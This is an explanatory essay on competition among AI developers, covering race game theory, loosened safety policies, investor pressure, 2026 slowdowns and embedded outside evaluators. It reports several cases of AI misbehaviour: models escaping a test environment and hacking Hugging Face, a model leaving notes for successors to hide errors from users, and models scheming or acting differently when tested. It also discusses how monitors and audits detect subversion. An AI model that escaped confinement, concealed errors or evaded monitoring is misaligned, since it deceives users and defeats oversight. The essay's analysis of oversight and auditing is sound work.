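Speed can be dangerous even when precautions require no sacrifice, because safety researchers need time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time at each level of capability to study existing systems. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this danger. In the paper's scenario, three companies compete while AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule limited the share of computing power that each company could spend on making models more capable, the period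 would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not forecasts. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between policies is more informative. If the companies kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Extra time helps much more in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month, partly without dedicated computing power. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra months, going slower could expose the world to dangerous systems for longer.

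Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partly. In this model, the pledge on outside auditing that six companies made in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast any of them can go.

The models are probably too optimistic about many risks because they assume that the harm is shared. A company that would perish in a disaster has a selfish reason to be careful, though in Gan's model each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients, so the developer has less reason to hold back than it would if it shared the harm equally. Stafford and colleagues also consider harm that falls mainly on whoever causes it. In that version, competitors no longer have a reason to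 move first just to stop a reckless rival, but they still take risks because they want to win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. An alternative model is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if sure that the other will, and otherwise will settle for a rabbit.

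*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, shows that the size of the risk can turn one game into the other. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 100 to a developer, losing it to a rival's safe AI costs 100, and a disaster costs everyone 900. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, nothing changes. A developer's expected payoffs are then:

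| The developer | Its rival | If the risk of disaster is 5% | If the risk of disaster is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | +50 | −100 |
| Holds back | Builds | −140 | −260 |
| Builds | Builds | −45 | −180 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds, but holding back is better if the rival holds back, which makes it a stag hunt. If W is the value of winning, X the cost of disaster and p the risk, the game changes when pX is larger than (1 − p)W, or:

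p > W / (W + X)

With these numbers the limit is 10%. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the limit would be 1%. The same tradeoff determines whether releasing a model is worthwhile, except that here the value of winning replaces the harm from delay.

The type of game determines what verification can achieve. In the stag hunt at a risk of 20%, a developer should hold back if it is more than about 44% confident that its rival will. At 12%, the game is still a stag hunt, but the developer would need to be about 81% confident. In either case, an inspector who could provide that confidence would solve the problem without penalties. At 5%, even a perfect inspector would not be enough, because a developer that knew its rival was holding back would gain 50 by building. Verification would then help only if cheating also had a serious consequence, such as a large fine or the rival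 starting to race again.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for companies that can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, both companies race, even if they can see each other's progress. When it is high enough, they can sustain restraint even if they see each other's progress only after a long delay. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable. Restraint can then depend on how quickly each company finds out that the other has sped up, because a company that can hide its progress for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

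This helps explain the disagreement with Armstrong over information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead, so close rivals can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, each company learns whether the other is still holding back and can respond if it is not. An arrangement that revealed whether a rival was holding back, but not exactly how capable its models were, might let companies respond in this way with less risk of encouraging close rivals to cut safety.

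Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that may each suspect the other will never stop racing. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, faster detection can backfire at first, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

The stag hunt also needs both sides to believe the danger is large. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The rival will build whatever the worried developer does, so the worried developer should build too, since −180 is better than −260. Inspections can't fix this disagreement, but shared evidence about the danger might. A commenter on the blog post also noted that an individual leader may value winning far more than the example assumes, perhaps because advanced AI might greatly extend that leader's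 own life. A higher W makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Executives' statements do not settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," as a player in a stag hunt would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer such a pause but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. That fits either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint. Neither executive had to give anything up to answer as he did.

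### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the risks of both an actual AI race and describing AI development as a race. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety.

The stag hunt shows how talk of a race could start one. At a 20% risk of disaster, a developer that is 60% confident its rival will hold back should hold back too. If talk of a race lowers that confidence to 40%, the developer should build, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The rival may then see it building and do the same, which would seem to confirm the talk. Hostile language could also increase enmity. In Armstrong's two-team example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

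Some people who talk about a race also benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen warned of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm the 2018 warning.

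The claim that AI developers are in a race can be self-interested and still be true, and companies would notice their rivals' new models whatever anyone called the competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, gentler language would not change the best choice unless it also changed what the players wanted. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an agreement to hold back would be very unstable, because being months behind might mean being behind for good. If he is right about how much the winner would gain, the pressure to race is real. But a leader who accepts his conclusion without checking whether the rival would hold back may give up an agreement that both sides wanted.

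## What have rivalry and investors' money done to safety practice?

Formal models show how competition could lead developers to cut back on safety. Since 2025, several developers have shortened tests, published documents late or loosened their promises. Such changes are usually easy to establish, but showing that a rival was the reason is much harder, because executives seldom say so and most changes have more than one cause.

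### Shorter tests, later documents

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 in 2023. The cause may have been haste, but automation can also shorten a review without making it worse. Under OpenAI's framework from the same month, the company runs automated tests on every covered model first and adds slower expert studies only where it wants more evidence. An outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped or cut short to tell haste from efficiency.

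The same framework stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model might manipulate people's political views. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it made the change because the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm. That explanation does not mention competitors, though dropping a category of tests does save time.

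Some system cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, some weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read Google's evidence that it was safe. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Competition plausibly contributed, since rivals were releasing models every few weeks, but neither company gave it as a reason.

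### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where a competitor has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to prove that they are.

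There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, but it applies only to misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the most permissive model, so if a rival already offers one, OpenAI's stricter filters mostly inconvenience its own customers. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model any less likely to act against instructions.

The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the safeguards if the rival improves, and by then OpenAI's model might be the most permissive one. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them, since each would only have to stay somewhat above the worst.

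OpenAI's rivals can also affect its decisions without the clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, redacted where necessary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. The framework is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI has lowered any.

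### What Anthropic no longer promises to do alone

In the September 2023 first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

Anthropic had loosened parts of its safety policy before 2026. It had promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without having defined the fourth as fully as it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. In its changelog, Anthropic gave the technical reason that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Earlier that month, it had removed sophisticated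 insiders from the threats that its third-level security had to withstand. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but there is no direct evidence that competition caused either change.

For the February 2026 rewrite, there is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of the rewritten policy, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and of the industry-wide measures it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, provided it has good evidence that they apply:

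| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
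| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is the main danger identified in the race models, and Anthropic does not firmly promise to delay in such a race, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances outside the table. The policy resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader must take fewer precautions to stay ahead as its lead shrinks.

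Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expects. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the rewrite: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Although a company that wants more freedom to release models will naturally prefer to blame its rivals and the government, the reasoning is coherent. Anthropic accepted new duties in exchange, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

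### What investors' money changes

Training a frontier model takes chips, buildings and electricity that the developer must pay for long before the model earns anything. Suppose a company owns $20 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. The chips lose $4 billion of value a year whether or not the company uses them, so a six-week delay that leaves them idle costs about $460 million. The cost is lower if the chips can serve customers in the meantime, and higher if a rival wins those customers.

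Safety measures use computing power too. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its models for signs of hacking or sabotage. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that skipped this monitoring could serve more customers with the same chips.

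Investors cover much of this spending, and the amounts have grown quickly. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A later funding round raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion, almost sixteen times as much. Anthropic then raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put its value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

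Investors who pay such prices expect enormous profits later, and a long pause would delay those profits. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 5% fall in the share price would erase $65 billion, as much as that earlier round raised. The company would lose no cash, but employees who hold shares would be poorer and new capital would cost more.

Share prices have not reacted consistently to talk of slowing down. Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). But Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day he announced a six-week delay in training its next model. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* points out that they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors may also think a delay of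 that length is worth accepting to reduce the risk of a disaster. These prices are evidence about incentives, but they do not show that any investor asked a developer to skip a test.

### Who can overrule the shareholders?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Directors have a lot of freedom in how they do this, and in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over it. The legal structure therefore allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it.

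Anthropic has added a stronger protection, a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

The trust has less say over the safety framework. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. If it objected strongly to a change in the framework, its main recourse would be to elect different directors, which is slow and drastic.

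Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so it seems less likely that one would overrule the other. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments before letting the restructuring go ahead, so OpenAI would probably have to deal with both offices before weakening the arrangement.

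These structures could stop outside shareholders from forcing a launch. They do less to relieve the pressure that comes from needing to raise more money next year, or from executives who want to win. They could also let a board rush out a model that shareholders want to delay.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, because a company can show that a responsible practice is feasible and then use market forces to spread it. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry.

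Amodei's best example is hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept an offer, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He writes that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

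Precautions can help a company recruit top researchers, who are scarce. This is a serious answer to the race models, which assume that precautions only slow a company down. If a precaution delays a company by a month but attracts people who save it two, a selfish rival will copy it, without any agreement or trust between them. This only works for practices that recruits can see and that help the company more than they hurt it. It should work well for publishing a policy, but much less well for delaying the sale of a finished model by six months.

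There is some evidence that other companies imitated Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. But governments were also pressing for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them, so Anthropic's example was one influence among several.

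The clearest case of rivalry affecting safety practice is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised the same that day, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down*.

Restraint over release timing seems harder to spread. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale. Companies have also loosened their promises in similar ways. OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on what rivals do in 2025, and Anthropic did the same in 2026, although there is no evidence that one copied the other.

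The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to run a "race to the top" on safety, and so induces others to join both races. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, so he does not consider this a good trade. He also worries that job candidates may name a safety practice mainly to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

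Amodei concedes much of the main objection, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. He adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind, which Zvi takes as a reason for Anthropic not to lead. Whether Anthropic has reduced risk overall depends on how fast and how careful the other companies would have been without it, and nobody can observe that. Amodei names no company, date or practice in his hiring story, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has reduced risk either. Anthropic's example has probably spread documents and techniques, but the evidence that it has led anyone to slow down is much weaker.

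### The turn of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that automation.

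Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to do this later, as Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, though some headlines presented the letter as a call to do it at once. The narrower request made the letter easier to sign. The letter is still the best direct evidence that the pressure exists, because the signatories work under it and most gave their names. They did not identify any test or safeguard that a company had cut.

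In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Help Net Security reported that the reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model at that level during development, not only before release. Having this rule in place beforehand may have helped slow OpenAI's work even as it raced with other developers.

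In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, an effect METR later measured at Anthropic, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries then coordinate on standards and limits, and that they finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

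Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two would be very useful. The right question to ask about any slowdown is how much researchers would learn during it. In Gan's model of the race, extra time reduces the danger only through such learning.

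Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, agreed with Amodei. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, but Altman saw no need to wait for them. Altman also wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI*.

Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called fears that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", although he later reached an agreement with several developers on policing their own models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, took Trump's side, telling him by phone in front of a conference audience, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Nvidia has an interest in fast development, so Huang's view is weak evidence about the risks, but he and Trump can both make a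 slowdown harder to organise.

Despite competitive pressure, the companies slowed down a little. On 28 September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

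Anthropic followed on 30 November. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News reported that Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect its models from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

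These delays count against the strongest version of the race to the bottom, in which no company can slow down unless its rivals do. They do not show how long a company could keep delaying if its rivals did not. Both companies slowed within months of each other and after a series of embarrassing incidents, when another accident would have been especially damaging. Gene Munster, an investor who thought the market had overreacted to Amodei's essay, compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

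### Sincere, commercial or both?

Amodei's September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called appeals to slow development self-serving, arguing that a slowdown protects the leading companies and that talk of danger is useful hype before a listing. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, suggested that if the leading developers feared superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits negotiated by the leading companies, because "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective".

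Sacks's suggestion is hard to carry out because two companies that agreed to hold back might break antitrust law, and others could catch up within months. But his point is a fair criticism of any developer that asks for regulation while doing nothing itself.

There is also good evidence that Amodei is sincere. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks Amodei is mostly honest and points out that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to shape it. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The essay was also unusual as advertising, because a company about to sell shares does not usually announce that its industry's product could cause a catastrophe within a year.

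Both motives were most likely at work, and many of Amodei's proposals serve both. Tighter limits on chip exports to China, for example, would slow foreign competitors and might also allow more time for safety research. The proposals that disadvantage Anthropic are more informative about its motives. Before it listed its shares, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could find and report embarrassing problems. The November delay may lose it customers, but Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after the listing, when the news could no longer lower the price at which the company sold its shares.

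Amodei has also left his position on a full pause unclear. In January 2026 he said he would prefer one if every competitor joined. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all those states. If he would not, his main disagreement with people who want to stop development is about whether developers can build such systems safely, and he could be sincere and still be wrong about that. Embedded evaluators could at least check narrower claims, such as whether Anthropic moved staff to safety work during those six weeks.

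## What access do outside checkers need?

The access an outside evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. To find out whether Anthropic moved staff to safety work during its six-week delay, an evaluator would need personnel records and conversations with the people who moved. Testing the company's models would not help. Yet until recently, developers mostly offered evaluators the chance to test a finished model shortly before release.

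### From the finished model to the training run

An evaluator who can only query a finished model can show that it has a dangerous ability or sometimes misbehaves, because one clear example is enough, but finding no example proves much less. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model comes too late if a model working inside the company has already interfered with the training of its successor. The paper also points out that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, which an evaluator cannot determine by querying the model.

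Access to a model's internals helps outside checkers tell when the model has recognised a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw version of this "chain of thought" may include a remark that the situation looks like a test. Researchers can also study the numerical activity inside the network, though this is harder to interpret.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Suppose early checkpoints lie to users and later ones do not. The later training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to lie only when nobody is checking. To tell which, an evaluator would want to know what tasks the model trained on and what behaviour was rewarded. Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to examine whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, according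 to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

Company documents can show what staff knew when they approved a release and whether they followed their own rules. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But the developer usually chooses which documents to hand over. A written answer is another claim by the developer, although a false answer is easier to disprove later if it is specific.

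In an interview, an employee can describe a disagreement that nobody wrote down, or explain that people rarely follow a written procedure that seems good. But people also forget things and protect their colleagues, so evaluators need to check interviews against records.

Evaluators who are present during training can ask for a log before anyone deletes it and raise a concern while the developer can still change course. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them watching models being developed and following the decisions about how to build and deploy them. But evaluators also need enough time to use their access. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated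 much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and speaks mainly about one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
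| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

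Suppose a developer claims that none of its models tried to get around its controls during internal use in the past six months. Staff ran a million sessions with the models in that time. Monitoring software flagged 40 sessions, and staff judged all 40 harmless.

At AAL-1, an auditor might read the 40 flagged sessions, test the model in similar situations and agree that the sessions look harmless. The auditor would be trusting that the monitor catches real attempts and covers all million sessions.

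An auditor at AAL-2 would test the monitor by staging 100 attempts and counting how many it flags. If it flags 70, it misses each attempt with a probability of about 0.3. If the million sessions contained three real attempts, the chance that it would miss all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. So if it flagged none, the auditor could be fairly confident that there were fewer than three, provided that real attempts resemble the staged ones and that a monitor which misses one is no more likely to miss the next. Reading sessions at random would work poorly by comparison. If ten of the million sessions contained a real attempt, an auditor who read 10,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

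The result still applies only to sessions the monitor covers. An auditor at AAL-3 would not accept the company's own list of places where its models run, and might rebuild the list from records of computing use. This could reveal a forgotten route to the models, like the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that someone had altered the logs or run a model on undisclosed hardware, which would require records the company could not tamper with.

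A conclusion at any level can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when one of them fails. In this example, replacing the monitor would trigger the withdrawal.

### Should evaluators verify claims or collect evidence?

Auditing assumes that there is a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes this the core of the job. It proposes that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

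1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Five days before Apollo published its principles, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation with METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims. Cotra writes that their claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company publishes a set of claims covering all the important questions. Cotra sees a lack of concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it, and thinks companies should publish much more of it. Outside investigators, in Cotra's view, should work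 like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them.

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Researchers at rival companies could then copy what works, even though social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. Scientists who gain less from fast development could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra admits that disclosure can never be complete. The Hugging Face report had an appendix on methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

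Apollo wrote its four claims to be checked, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness. A single incident would refute the third. An evaluator could test the fourth by deliberately training a model to subvert its controls and seeing whether the monitors detect it. The second is weaker, since people can disagree about which evaluations count as strong. A company could make even the third easier to satisfy by limiting it to a few models and a few quiet months.

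Cotra is probably right about the order for now. An evaluator who checks only stated claims will miss dangers that the company has not thought of, such as the one posed by Anthropic's contractor platforms. But open-ended investigation can shift the burden of proof from the developer to a small outside team, which has to produce the evidence while the developer makes no claims that the team could disprove.

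### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Amodei and Altman both promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and weeks of bargaining over the details followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

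Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The third tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

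Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

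The exclusion of architecture matters because Apollo's fourth claim assumes that a model reasons in a form people can read, and a change in architecture could move some of the reasoning out of text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing such secrets to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

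Clubic also reports that METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but few people at METR can then check the evaluators' judgement against the underlying evidence.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established process, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is fair if METR's work is treated as a full audit. It is less serious if the six pick a few important questions and say plainly what they did not examine.

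### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will assess OpenAI's four claims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, so that work is closer to technical help than to a check on the company.

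The terms that Apollo and Transluce have disclosed are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Selected alignment tests |
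| Contact with staff | Open, outside a few excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence | Own report; redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

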